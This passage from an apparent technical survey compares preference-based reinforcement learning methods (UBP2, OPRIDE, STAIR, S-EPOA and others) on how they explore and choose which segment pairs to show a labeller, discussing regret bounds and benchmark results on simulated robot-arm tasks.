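Replanning at every step limits the damage from an inaccurate dynamics model, since the robot follows each plan for only one step. It also takes a lot of computation. With seven-step plans, the planner simulates 6 × 512 × 7, or about 21,500, steps for each real one.

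The score of a plan with H steps is

score = Σ γᵗ · [ r + λ₁ · u(reward) + λ₂ · u(dynamics) ] + γᴴ · [ q + λ₃ · u(value) ]

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0 to H − 1 and γ is the discount factor. The average predicted reward at a step is r, and q is the average predicted value of the state where the plan ends. Each u is the uncertainty of one ensemble, and the λs are weights. Without the three u terms, the planner would simply maximise the expected return.

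Consider again the robot arm that has learned to press on a drawer's front. In this invented example, each column is already added up over the plan and all three weights are 0.5:

| Plan | Expected return | Reward uncertainty | Dynamics uncertainty | Value uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the front | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Hook the handle | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

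A planner that maximised expected return would keep pressing. UBP2 instead hooks the handle, which gives the labeller something new to compare. But UBP2 can only choose to do this if the handle can be hooked within a 7-step plan, or if the value models already assign some value to getting close to hooking it.

The program adjusts the weights during training by comparing the current policy with a copy that lags behind it. The weights rise when the current policy's actions are less uncertain than the copy's and fall when they are more uncertain.

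Planning stops when the feedback budget runs out, and a separate policy network that has been learning from the same experience takes over. This network needs far less computation than the planner, and exploration can no longer improve the reward model without new human preferences. Judging by the published settings, planning lasts for about 100,000 to 520,000 of the million training steps, depending on the task.

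### An unusual rule for choosing pairs

Every 2,500 steps, UBP2 sends 12 to 50 pairs of segments to a scripted teacher. For each candidate pair, every reward model predicts the probability that the first segment wins. The pair's score is the mean of these probabilities plus their standard deviation, and the program picks the pairs with the highest scores. Here are three pairs, each rated by three models:

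| Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | UBP2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 1.01 |

A disagreement rule would pick the first pair, which UBP2 ranks last, below even the second pair, where all three models already agree on the answer. Nabail and colleagues describe UBP2's rule as favouring segments with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, but the probability of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Two equally excellent segments therefore have a mean win probability of 0.5, while a poor segment paired with a terrible one can have 0.95.

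In the experiments, the rule consistently beat entropy and disagreement selection on difficult arm tasks. Entropy selection, which looks for pairs with a mean near 0.5, had an average success rate of only 0.1% on Door Open. The rule's success is surprising, because the reward models learn little from an answer they can already predict. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the rule keeps testing the models' most confident predictions. If the models wrongly assign a high reward to some behaviour, the planner will select it, and a single unexpected answer will then produce a large correction.

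### Results on ten arm tasks

Nabail and colleagues compared UBP2 with RUNE, MRN and a version of UBP2 without optimism in planning or query selection. They did 10 to 15 runs of UBP2 per task. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over one million training steps.

| Task | Queries | UBP2 | No optimism | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 500 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
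| Window Close | 500 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Handle Press | 1,000 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Coffee Button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Faucet Open | 2,000 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 80.1 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 70.7 | 61.5 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
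| Hammer | 10,000 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Average | | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

These scores reflect success throughout training, not just at the end, so an agent that fails for 300,000 steps and then always succeeds would score 70. Because earlier success raises the score, it measures sample efficiency at a fixed number of queries. Nabail and colleagues also cut the feedback budget on two tasks and found that UBP2 remained effective, but two tasks are too few to estimate how many queries optimism saves.

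Without optimism, UBP2 averaged only about two points more than RUNE, so the learned dynamics model alone added little. Optimism added 13.5 points to the average, about half of which came from Sweep Into and Drawer Open. UBP2 may also have benefited from tuning, because Nabail and colleagues chose the plan length separately for each task. On Sweep Into, lengthening plans from 7 to 11 steps reduced its score from 36.4 to 15.0.

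Results were mixed on two tasks that used camera images instead of state variables. On Walker Walk, UBP2 did about as well as the version without optimism, and both beat the methods without a dynamics model. On Cheetah Run, the methods without a dynamics model did best.

In another test, Nabail and colleagues reversed the sign of the uncertainty terms after training, so the planner avoided uncertain plans. Success on Drawer Open fell from 77.7 to 30.8. They suspect that UBP2's uncertainty is useful for exploring but is not a reliable measure of risk.

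### Where the gain comes from

To find out which parts of UBP2 matter, Nabail and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1 |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5 |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3 |
| Without dynamics uncertainty | 69.8 |
| Without optimistic query selection | 69.3 |
| Without any of the four | 62.6 |

Removing the reward-uncertainty term, the closest equivalent of RUNE's bonus, lowered performance by only 0.6 points, compared with 6.8 for removing optimistic query selection. So about half of UBP2's gain depends on which pairs the labeller sees, and most of the rest seems to come from trying movements whose results the dynamics models cannot predict.

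Other versions that omit two of the planning terms support this. With them, each term's effect can be measured in three comparisons, all using optimistic query selection. On average, the reward term added 0.5 points, the value term 2.9 and the dynamics term 5.3.

Uncertainty about the reward may still be useful. Each value model learns from the predictions of its own reward model, so when the reward models disagree, the value models tend to disagree too. Removing the reward term therefore leaves some reward uncertainty in the score. The results are also noisy, since adding the reward term raised the average by 3.5 points when the value term was absent but lowered it by 2.7 when the dynamics term was absent instead.

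UBP2 plans with its dynamics models, and visiting states that they predict badly improves them. This may explain why the dynamics term is important for UBP2, even though RUNE beat a bonus for dynamics disagreement in the experiments of Liang and colleagues, whose agent did not plan.

Query selection had the more consistent effect. Removing it lowered success on all ten tasks, including by 25 points on Sweep Into. Removing the reward term lowered success on six tasks and raised it on four, including from 70.7 to 84.5 on Door Open. These reduced versions had only five runs per task. The ablation also lacks a version with optimistic query selection and ordinary planning, which would show how much the selection rule improves success without help from exploration.

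### A bound on episodes

Nabail and colleagues also prove a limit on UBP2's regret. Here, regret is the gap between the return of the best policy and the agent's return, added up over N episodes. With high probability, it is at most of the order of

H³ · √N · (D^1.5 + R^1.5) + e

where H is the length of a plan. D and R are the maximum information gains for the dynamics and the reward, which measure how much noisy observations could reveal about each. The last term, e, is the accumulated error of the value model. If the whole expression grows more slowly than N, the regret is called sublinear, and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

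The proof makes several assumptions:

- The dynamics and the reward are smooth in a sense defined by a known kernel, a formula for how similar two situations are.
- The agent models both with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a prediction and an error margin, and these margins are reliable everywhere.
- The planner always finds the plan with the highest score, though an extension of the proof allows for planning errors.
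- The uncertainty of the value model is proportional to the uncertainty that the dynamics and reward models build up along a run.

UBP2 uses ensembles of neural networks, and Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles' margins may be unreliable. The error estimates from Singh's ensemble, for example, were far too low.

The bound also weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. A Meta-World task has 43 inputs, 39 for the observation and 4 for the action. With the common RBF kernel, the bound is √N multiplied by the 66th power of log N, and the second factor is about 10⁵⁵ after 1,000 episodes. The regret is sublinear in theory, but the bound is too loose to be useful for an experiment of realistic size.

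More importantly for feedback efficiency, the bound does not include the number of preference queries. The proof assumes that the reward model is already reliable within its margins and does not derive this from the labeller's answers. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that the role of preference learning could be more explicit, but say that including it would require stronger assumptions, such as the linear reward that Zhan and colleagues used for their label bound.

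### Bounds that count queries

Pavlovic and colleagues study a similar problem, but their proof covers learning the reward from comparisons. In each of K rounds, their algorithm, PROSTO, runs two policies from the same starting state and gets one answer comparing the results. K therefore counts both queries and pairs of episodes, so a regret bound in terms of K limits both.

Both papers cover the Matérn family of kernels, whose parameter ν sets how smooth the functions are. Each regret bound grows as a power of N or K, with an exponent that depends on how ν compares with the number of inputs d. Regret is sublinear when the exponent is below 1. The exponents for UBP2 leave out the value-model error e.

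| Smoothness | UBP2, power of N | PROSTO, power of K |
|---|---|---|
| ν = d/2 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| ν = d | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| ν = 2d | 0.80 | 0.73 |

PROSTO's regret is sublinear for every ν, while UBP2's bound requires ν to be larger than d. Nabail and colleagues think this condition may be too strict. But even PROSTO's guarantee is weak. At an exponent of 0.83, halving the average regret takes about 64 times as many queries. The bound also contains κ, the factor for one-sided comparisons, which grows exponentially with the length of a run. For runs of 10 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, κ is about 22,000. Whether PROSTO's rate is the best possible is an open question.

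PROSTO explores by adding random noise to its reward estimate, because an exact bonus for a whole run would require knowing the run in advance. Other researchers also use randomness because optimistic choices are hard to compute. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that their random sampling of reward weights has regret of order √(κd³T) after T rounds, where d here is the number of reward features. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, samples both the reward and the dynamics from those that remain plausible. UBP2 instead plans optimistically with an approximate planner.

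When there are no transitions to learn, the only unknown is the reward, and the bounds are much better. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, study a learner that picks two options per round, such as two films to recommend, and observes which one the user prefers. Every round is one query. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair that maximises

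estimated reward of the first + estimated reward of the second + uncertainty about their difference

The uncertainty is zero if both options are the same, which discourages the learner from comparing an option with itself. GINOP's regret grows roughly as √T, so halving the average regret takes about four times as many queries. In this bound, κ affects only a smaller term. As the learner improves, it compares two nearly optimal options, so the probability of each answer approaches 0.5, where answers are most informative. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards.

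GINOP searches for two good options because its regret includes every poor option it tries. UBP2's selection rule tends to pair a stronger segment with a weaker one, and showing the weaker one requires no new data because both segments are already in the buffer.

### Asking less often

A learner can also skip the query in some rounds, but Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that making fewer queries limits how low a regret it can guarantee. Ignoring constants and the number of actions, an algorithm that guarantees a regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds must make about 10,000 queries on some problem, or one per round. If it guarantees a regret of at most 1,000, the minimum falls to about 100 queries. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*,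 give an algorithm that comes close to the best possible trade-off between regret and queries when the environment has a linear structure.

The hard problems in this proof are those in which the best action is only slightly better than the alternatives. If it is better by at least a fixed gap Δ, a learner can eventually stop asking for preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) presents an algorithm that asks only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. With d features, it needs on the order of d²/Δ² queries, regardless of the number of rounds. For ten features, d²/Δ² is 400 when the gap is 0.5 and 40,000 when the gap is 0.05.

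However, more comparisons cannot replace experience of the environment. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives a regret bound with one part from comparisons and another from transitions. Getting comparisons from four sources instead of one halves the comparison part but leaves the transition part unchanged.

### Exploring within a fixed dataset

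The agent in OPRIDE, a method by Yang and colleagues, never acts in the environment during training, so the method explores only by choosing which recordings to ask about. It picks the pair whose difference in value its models disagree about most, then updates its reward and value models after each answer before picking the next pair. In the main experiments it had 10 queries per task.

OPRIDE chooses its preference queries optimistically but trains the final policy cautiously. An agent limited to recorded data cannot try an overrated behaviour and find out that it fails, so OPRIDE lowers the discount factor wherever the value estimates vary most. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its weight. At 0.7, one of the values that worked well, it keeps less than 0.1%, so uncertain estimates of distant reward have almost no influence.

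This caution accounts for some of OPRIDE's advantage. In the seven-task test of selection rules, random queries averaged 58 with the changing discount factor, while a standard method without it averaged 46.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of queries. The first column of scores below comes from training on the same recordings with a reward of zero everywhere.

| Task | Zero reward | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries | 100 queries |
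|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 38.1 | 50.3 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
| Coffee Push | 7.6 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 50.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 84.0 |

Ten answers made a large difference on Coffee Push. On Push, learning from 10 answers scored lower than using a reward of zero in this test, but learning from 13 scored higher, at 63.7. Answers beyond the first 30 added little on any of the four tasks. In six simulated mazes with 10 queries each, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 against 52.8 for IDRL, a smaller lead than on Meta-World.

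OPRIDE also worked with human answers. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, and OPRIDE scored highest on all five. In Breakout it scored 257 points, while the next best method, IDRL, scored 154.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the final policy's shortfall. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of queries, and another shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of recordings. Quadrupling the number of queries therefore halves the first part but leaves the second unchanged. This version of the bound assumes the agent can carry out new runs for the labeller to compare. If all queries come from the recordings, as in the experiments, the bound gains a third part that more queries also don't reduce. It depends on how well the recordings cover the states the best policy would visit.

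Coverage was favourable in the Meta-World experiments. Of the 1,000 recordings per task, 50 came from a program written to solve the task, with some noise added to its actions. The other 950 came from the same program with most of its actions replaced by random ones. OPRIDE therefore needed few answers partly because its recordings already included examples of the right behaviour, which an agent like UBP2's has to discover.

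## Stage-aware query selection and how it differs from exploration

Queries can be wasteful even when the buffer is full of useful behaviour. Suppose a robot arm opens a drawer about half the time, so the buffer contains plenty of both reaching and pulling. If a query pairs a segment of the arm reaching for the handle with one of it pulling, the labeller will probably choose the pulling because it is closer to the goal. That choice gives no information about how to reach or pull better.

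In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) use the term "stage misalignment" for queries that compare segments from different phases of a task. Their method favours pairs from the same phase. This changes which behaviours the labeller compares, and affects what the agent tries only indirectly, through the labeller's answers.

### Why comparisons between stages teach little

Luan and colleagues give two reasons to avoid such queries. The first is based on event segmentation theory, the idea in cognitive science that people divide a continuous action into separate events. Comparing behaviour from different events takes more mental effort, so the answers may be ambiguous. The second is that labellers may favour one stage regardless of how well the agent performs it, which the paper calls stage reward bias.

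The two reasons partly conflict, since a labeller who always prefers the later stage will find the question easy. The paper's evidence mainly supports the second reason. The researchers themselves compared 20 pairs of one-second segments per task, taken from well-trained agents, and tended to prefer the segment that started later.

People also differ in what they judge. The usual formula assumes that they add up the reward in each segment, but Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that they often judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible from its starting point. A labeller who adds up reward might prefer clumsy pulling to skilful reaching, while one who judges the shortfall might prefer the reaching. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that when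 two segments begin in the same state, the value of that state cancels out when their shortfalls are compared. If the segments also end in equally promising states, the two kinds of labeller should agree. Same-stage pairs come closer to meeting these conditions, which is another reason to use them.

### Counting the comparisons

The theoretical argument for STAIR treats learning from preferences as a sorting problem. It assumes that each stage is a single state with several possible actions, that the agent always passes through the stages in the same order, and that the labeller never makes a mistake.

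Suppose there are ten stages with five actions each. Sorting n items takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons, so

all 50 stage-action pairs together: 50 × log₂ 50 ≈ 282

five actions in each of ten stages: 10 × 5 × log₂ 5 ≈ 116

Sorting within stages therefore takes about 59% fewer comparisons. Both figures are approximate. Each answer can at best halve the number of possible orderings, which gives minimums of log₂(50!) ≈ 214 and 10 × log₂(5!) ≈ 69. The agent also doesn't need a full ordering. It can find the best of five actions with four error-free comparisons, or 40 for all ten stages. Luan and colleagues analyse the worst case, in which the agent must sort every stage completely to identify the best policy.

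The predicted saving is larger under strong stage reward bias, when answers about different stages give no information about which action to take. Of the 1,225 possible pairs in the example, only 100 come from the same stage, so random selection would need about 1,420 queries to get 116 useful ones. With 20 stages, it would need about 5,750 queries to get the 232 useful comparisons. Doubling the number of stages doubles the number of queries needed with same-stage selection but roughly quadruples it with random selection.

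Luan and colleagues also simulated a chain of 100 stages with five actions each, and same-stage queries again led to faster learning than random ones. But the versions of *PEBBLE* and RUNE they ran choose queries by disagreement among reward models rather than at random. Once a few answers have established that pulling beats reaching, all the reward models should predict the same answer to such questions, so these methods should mostly stop selecting them. The sorting argument therefore probably overstates how many queries same-stage selection saves compared with these methods.

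### Temporal distance

To apply this idea to a robot, a program has to recognise stages without a person defining them. STAIR uses temporal distance, which measures how readily the current policy gets from one state to another. For states x and y,

d(x, y) = log [ p(y from y) / p(y from x) ]

where p(y from x) is the probability that an agent starting at x will be found at y later, with later times counting for less. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent passes through y only once. If it always gets from x to y in 10 steps, the distance is 0.10. If it takes 50 steps, the distance is 0.50, and if it takes 50 steps but succeeds only half the time, the distance is 1.20.

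A neural network learns these distances by contrastive training:

1. The program takes a batch of pairs of states. In each pair, the second state came after the first in the same run.
2. The network scores every possible match between a first state and a second state in the batch.
3. Training raises the scores of the true pairs and lowers the scores of the mismatched ones.

The score is a term that depends only on the second state minus a term that depends on both states. After ideal training, the subtracted term equals the temporal distance. The method uses no stage labels and doesn't divide the task into a fixed number of stages.

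The time step at which the agent recorded each state would be a simpler measure, but the same time step can fall in different stages of the task as the policy changes. An untrained arm might take 80 steps to reach the handle and a trained one 20, so at step 50 the arm may still be reaching in an old recording but already pulling in a new one. STAIR avoids this problem by retraining the distance network on fresh experience as the policy changes. In the experiments, versions that used time steps or updated the distance less often did worse.

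### From distances to queries

STAIR compares two segments using only their first and last states. It averages four temporal distances: start to start, end to end, the start of one segment to the end of the other, and the end of one to the start of the other. The following example measures distance simply as the number of steps between two points in a typical run:

| Part of the run covered by each segment | Start to start | End to end | Start to end | End to start | Average |
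|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60 and 40–60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 20–80 and 20–80 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 20–40 and 60–80 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The segments in the second row match perfectly but cover so much of the run that they probably include several stages, so the pair gets a larger distance than the pair in the first row. Temporal distance also depends on direction, which the example leaves out. A policy that opens drawers but never closes them can get from a closed drawer to an open one but not back. All four distances are measured from the first segment to the second, so a pair's score can depend on which segment the program lists first.

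The program then rescales stage distance and disagreement to between 0 and 1 and picks the pairs with the highest scores:

score = (c_stage − stage distance) × (c_state + disagreement)

The two constants control how much each factor matters:

| Pair | Stage distance | Disagreement | Score with constants 1 and 0.1 | Score with constants 2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ways of pulling | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.14 |
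| Reaching and pulling | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The program picks the same-stage pair by a wide margin when the constants are 1 and 0.1, but narrowly picks the other pair when they are 2 and 0.1, the values in STAIR's main experiments. With those values, the first factor ranges only from 1 to 2, so stage distance can at most halve a score, while disagreement can multiply it by up to 11. As tested, STAIR therefore selects mainly by disagreement, with a moderate preference for same-stage pairs.

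Luan and colleagues tried four combinations of constants. Success rates ranged from 98.7% to 100% on Door Open and from 87.8% to 93.6% on Sweep Into, with no clear pattern. These results suggest that the method doesn't need careful tuning, but they don't show how strictly a program should keep to one stage.

### Results on arm tasks

The main experiments used six Meta-World tasks and a button-pushing task from RoboDesk, another simulated robot-arm benchmark. A scripted teacher answered between 1,000 and 20,000 queries per run, depending on the task, and each method had five runs. STAIR did better than PEBBLE, RUNE, QPA, MRN and RIME on all seven tasks and came close to 100% success on most of them.

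STAIR begins with the same 9,000 steps of practice as *PEBBLE*, so it does explore before the first query. It adds no exploration bonus afterwards. Because the two methods share most of their settings and differ mainly in how they choose pairs, the comparison between them is good evidence about query selection. The table shows success rates on Door Open with four budgets:

| Queries | STAIR | PEBBLE |
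|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.0% ± 23.2 | 20.0% ± 17.9 |
| 2,000 | 77.8% ± 11.7 | 28.8% ± 17.0 |
| 5,000 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 85.6% ± 12.8 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 92.5% ± 6.5 |

How much feedback this saves depends on the target. Linear interpolation between *PEBBLE*'s results suggests that it would need about 3,200 queries to match STAIR's 52%, more than six times as many as STAIR used, and about 4,600 to match its 78%, about 2.3 times as many. These estimates are rough, and Luan and colleagues published a comparison across budgets for only this task.

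The comparison with RUNE is weaker evidence about exploration than it seems, because Luan and colleagues used RUNE's fastest decay rate. That rate removes almost the entire exploration bonus within 5,000 steps, the interval between feedback sessions on the arm tasks. This version of RUNE was therefore almost the same as PEBBLE for nearly all of training. Slower decay rates would have been a fairer test.

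RUNE also did badly when the scripted teacher gave wrong answers 10% of the time:

| Method | Door Open, 5,000 queries | Sweep Into, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| STAIR | 99.9% | 49.1% |
| PEBBLE | 91.4% | 29.6% |
| RUNE | 63.2% | 11.8% |

When some answers were wrong, STAIR kept its lead, but its success rate on Sweep Into fell from 91.1% to 49.1%. PEBBLE's success rate on Door Open rose slightly, from 85.6% to 91.4%, which shows how much results can vary by chance.

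As in the SENIOR experiments, no pair is harder for the scripted teacher to compare than any other, so STAIR's gains must come from more informative answers.

### Walking tasks and human judgements

Luan and colleagues also tested STAIR on three walking and running tasks that have no obvious stages. It did better than PEBBLE and about as well as the other methods. They suggest that STAIR creates a natural curriculum. Early on, a four-legged robot often falls, so states before and after a fall are close in temporal distance, and the labeller compares them. As the robot becomes steadier, it rarely falls, so the distance between these states grows and the queries shift towards different ways of moving. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require tracking which queries STAIR chose as training progressed.

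In a separate study, the researchers judged whether both segments in pairs chosen by STAIR and *PEBBLE* showed the same stage. They made 50 judgements per task without knowing which method had chosen each pair. They judged more of STAIR's pairs to show the same stage, which supports temporal distance as a measure of stages. But they didn't measure whether people answer same-stage questions faster or more accurately, so the claim that stage alignment makes labelling easier is still largely untested.

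### When the agent can choose between stages

In their analysis, Luan and colleagues assume that a task is a fixed chain of stages, in which the agent either stays in its current stage or moves to the next. To test whether real tasks have this structure, they trained a classifier to predict the time step from a single state in recordings of expert behaviour on three Meta-World tasks. It was correct 81% of the time. They prove that the square of this accuracy, about 0.66, is a lower bound on how well the task divides into stages, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

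High accuracy shows that states change predictably over time, which needn't mean that the task has separate stages. If a car drove down a straight road at constant speed, the classifier could identify every time step from the car's position. The recordings also came from experts, whereas a robot that is still learning may drop a cup and have to reach for it again, and the chain doesn't allow going back.

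The fixed order matters because same-stage comparisons can't show how valuable one stage is relative to another. Suppose the labeller compares only reaching with reaching and pulling with pulling, and the reward model learns these rewards per step:

| Behaviour | Learned reward | Learned reward with 0.5 added to pulling |
|---|---|---|
| Poor reaching | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Good reaching | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Poor pulling | 0.1 | 0.6 |
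| Good pulling | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Both versions fit every answer equally well. In a 100-step episode, an arm that reaches well for 20 steps and then pulls well for 80 earns 32 under the first version and 72 under the second. An arm that hovers near the handle for all 100 steps, which counts as good reaching, earns 40 under either. An arm trained on the first version therefore learns to hover and never open the drawer. If every run had to spend 20 steps reaching and 80 pulling, the added 0.5 would not change the best policy.

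Knox and colleagues describe a similar problem when a single constant is added to the reward of every step. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal this constant. Without discounting, if the agent can return to an earlier state and earn a positive total on the way, its best policy is to repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, its best policy is to end the episode. Giving all episodes the same length removes the effect of a single constant, but not the effect of a separate constant for each stage, as the hovering arm shows.

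STAIR is probably less vulnerable than this example suggests, because with its usual constants it still selects some queries that compare different stages. Segments can also cross from one stage to the next, and what a neural network learns about one stage may generalize to another. But the problem should get worse as selection becomes stricter, and it matters most in tasks where the agent can skip a stage, repeat it or choose between several routes. Testing STAIR on a task with two routes, one of them clearly worse, would show how serious the problem is.

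### Other ways to use stages

Several recent methods get the order of stages from sources other than preference queries. *SARM* (2025) trains a reward model on recordings in which people have marked the subtasks. One part of the model predicts the current stage and another predicts progress within it. *Grana* (2026) identifies the unfinished subtask from a written description, estimates its progress and adds credit for the subtasks already completed. If four subtasks count equally, a robot halfway through the third has made 62.5% progress. The credit for completed subtasks ranks later stages above earlier ones, which same-stage comparisons don't do, so it would make pulling worth more than hovering.

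*RoboLongR* (2026) also trains its reward model on the order of stages. It then uses each run's final success or failure to find failures that repeatedly receive high scores, such as an arm that hovers without pulling.

*STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) divides runs into stages with hand-written rules. For example, reaching ends when the gripper touches the object, and grasping ends when the object rises above a small height. The program compares two attempts at a stage only if the previous stage succeeded, and it measures how well the robot performed the stage, such as by its average distance to the object while reaching. This guarantees aligned comparisons without any human answers, but a programmer must write new rules for each type of task, which STAIR's learned distance makes unnecessary.

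### When comparisons between contexts help

Research on language models gives a reason not to confine comparisons to one context. A prompt, the text a model responds to, is somewhat like a stage, because the model doesn't choose it but has to choose a good response. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, found that allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made reward learning more efficient in most of their tests, and the improvement appeared with all eight selection rules they tried. This conflicts with the sorting argument, by which such comparisons should be a waste.

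*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) offers an explanation. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, so a labeller who sometimes makes mistakes is more likely to rank them correctly. The sorting argument assumes a labeller who is always right, so it leaves out this benefit. It also assumes a separate reward for each action in each stage, so a comparison between stages can't teach anything about other actions. But a neural network can learn features that apply across contexts, such as smooth movement or polite wording.

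However, the result may not hold for people labelling robot videos. Shen and colleagues got their preference labels from existing reward models, which can score any two responses on the same scale. A person may find it much harder to compare a good grasp with a slow approach.

### Choosing pairs by skill

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different kind of poor query, in which the two segments are too similar to tell apart. In its tests with human labellers, answers matched the true reward less often as the difference between segments shrank. It also shows that choosing queries by the reward models' disagreement can make this problem worse. If the models' errors are equally large for every segment, the variance of their predictions is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the average predicted probability that one segment wins. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched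 pair and 0.09 for a pair with p = 0.9, so choosing by disagreement tends to pick evenly matched pairs. In practice, the models' errors are larger for unfamiliar behaviour, so disagreement is useful for more than finding such pairs.

S-EPOA changes both exploration and query selection. Before the first query, the agent practises a range of skills. The policy receives an extra input z that specifies the skill, and it earns

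bonus = log q(s | z) − log p(s)

where q(s | z) estimates how typical state s is of skill z, and p(s) is how common the state is overall. The second term rewards rare states, like *PEBBLE*'s practice bonus. The first encourages each skill to produce recognisably different behaviour.

When choosing queries, the program predicts the return of each skill under the current reward model and picks the pairs with the highest

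score = (1 + difference in predicted return) × (1 + disagreement)

with both quantities rescaled to between 0 and 1. A pair with a return difference of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores 2.70, while a pair with 0.1 and 0.9 scores 2.09.

Mu and colleagues tested this with a scripted teacher that answered at random if the total rewards of the two runs differed by less than 30% of the recent average. The table shows the share of queries that this teacher could tell apart:

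| Task | Disagreement selection | S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 33% | 48% |
| Walker-run | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped-walk | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped-run | 25% | 29% |

Even with S-EPOA, more than half of the answers were random, and the improvement on the four-legged robot was small. S-EPOA still learned better than PEBBLE, RUNE and RIME on most tasks. It also learned faster with a perfect teacher on Quadruped-run, so fewer random answers can't be the only reason for its success.

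In a test at several query budgets, S-EPOA averaged a return of 444 with 500 queries and 464 with 1,000. SURF, a version of *PEBBLE* that creates extra training examples from its recordings, averaged 404 and 438. Results varied between runs by about 40 points for S-EPOA and 100 for SURF, so this is weak evidence that S-EPOA needs fewer queries.

S-EPOA and STAIR could also select different pairs in an arm task. A skill that pulls a drawer will probably have a much higher predicted return than one that only reaches for it. S-EPOA would therefore tend to pair them, while STAIR would lower that pair's score. Luan and colleagues did not include S-EPOA in their comparison. A rule combining the two ideas would select clearly different ways of performing the same stage, much as SENIOR selects distinct movements.

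### Exploration and stage-aware selection compared

| | Exploration | Stage-aware selection |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | When the agent gathers experience | When the program picks pairs from the buffer |
| Main cost | Environment steps, plus wear and risk on a physical robot | Computing, plus some information about how stages compare |
| Problem it solves | The agent has never tried the behaviour it needs | The agent has tried it, but the queries don't show how to do it better |
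| When it cannot help | The buffer is already varied and the queries are poor | The buffer contains nothing from the later stages |

An arm that has only waved above the table needs exploration, however well the program matches its segments, but once it pulls the drawer in half of its runs, it needs better comparisons more than new places to visit. Hu and colleagues had already found that a query can improve the reward model overall without improving the policy, and a comparison between reaching and pulling can have the same problem.

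Between these two cases, the approaches affect each other. Suppose 95% of the segments in the buffer show reaching and 5% show pulling. If the program pairs them at random, about 90% of pairs compare reaching with reaching, 9.5% compare reaching with pulling, and 0.25% compare pulling with pulling. A strict same-stage rule would discard the mixed pairs, leaving pulling in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 queries. But the mixed pairs are the ones from which the arm would learn that pulling is better than reaching, which is what it most needs to learn at this point.

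If exploration raises the share of pulling to 30%, pulling appears in about 16% of same-stage pairs, and the labeller can start to teach the arm to pull well. Stage-aware selection should therefore become more useful as exploration succeeds. STAIR's disagreement term may help in the meantime by favouring unfamiliar behaviour. But the distance network has few examples of pulling at first, so its estimates may be least reliable for the newest stage.

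The length of the segments may matter more than either selection rule. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers who weigh several goals differently, gained only modestly from choosing uncertain pairs instead of random ones. At a fixed budget, how much behaviour each query covered mattered much more. But longer segments are more likely to cross several stages, which makes it harder to keep comparisons aligned.

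### Experiments that combine the two

Luan and colleagues did not test STAIR with an exploration bonus during training. In the closest experiment, Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA on Quadruped-run with and without practice, using either skill-based or disagreement selection in each case. Practice improved results considerably under both selection rules, and skill-based selection improved them further when practice was included.

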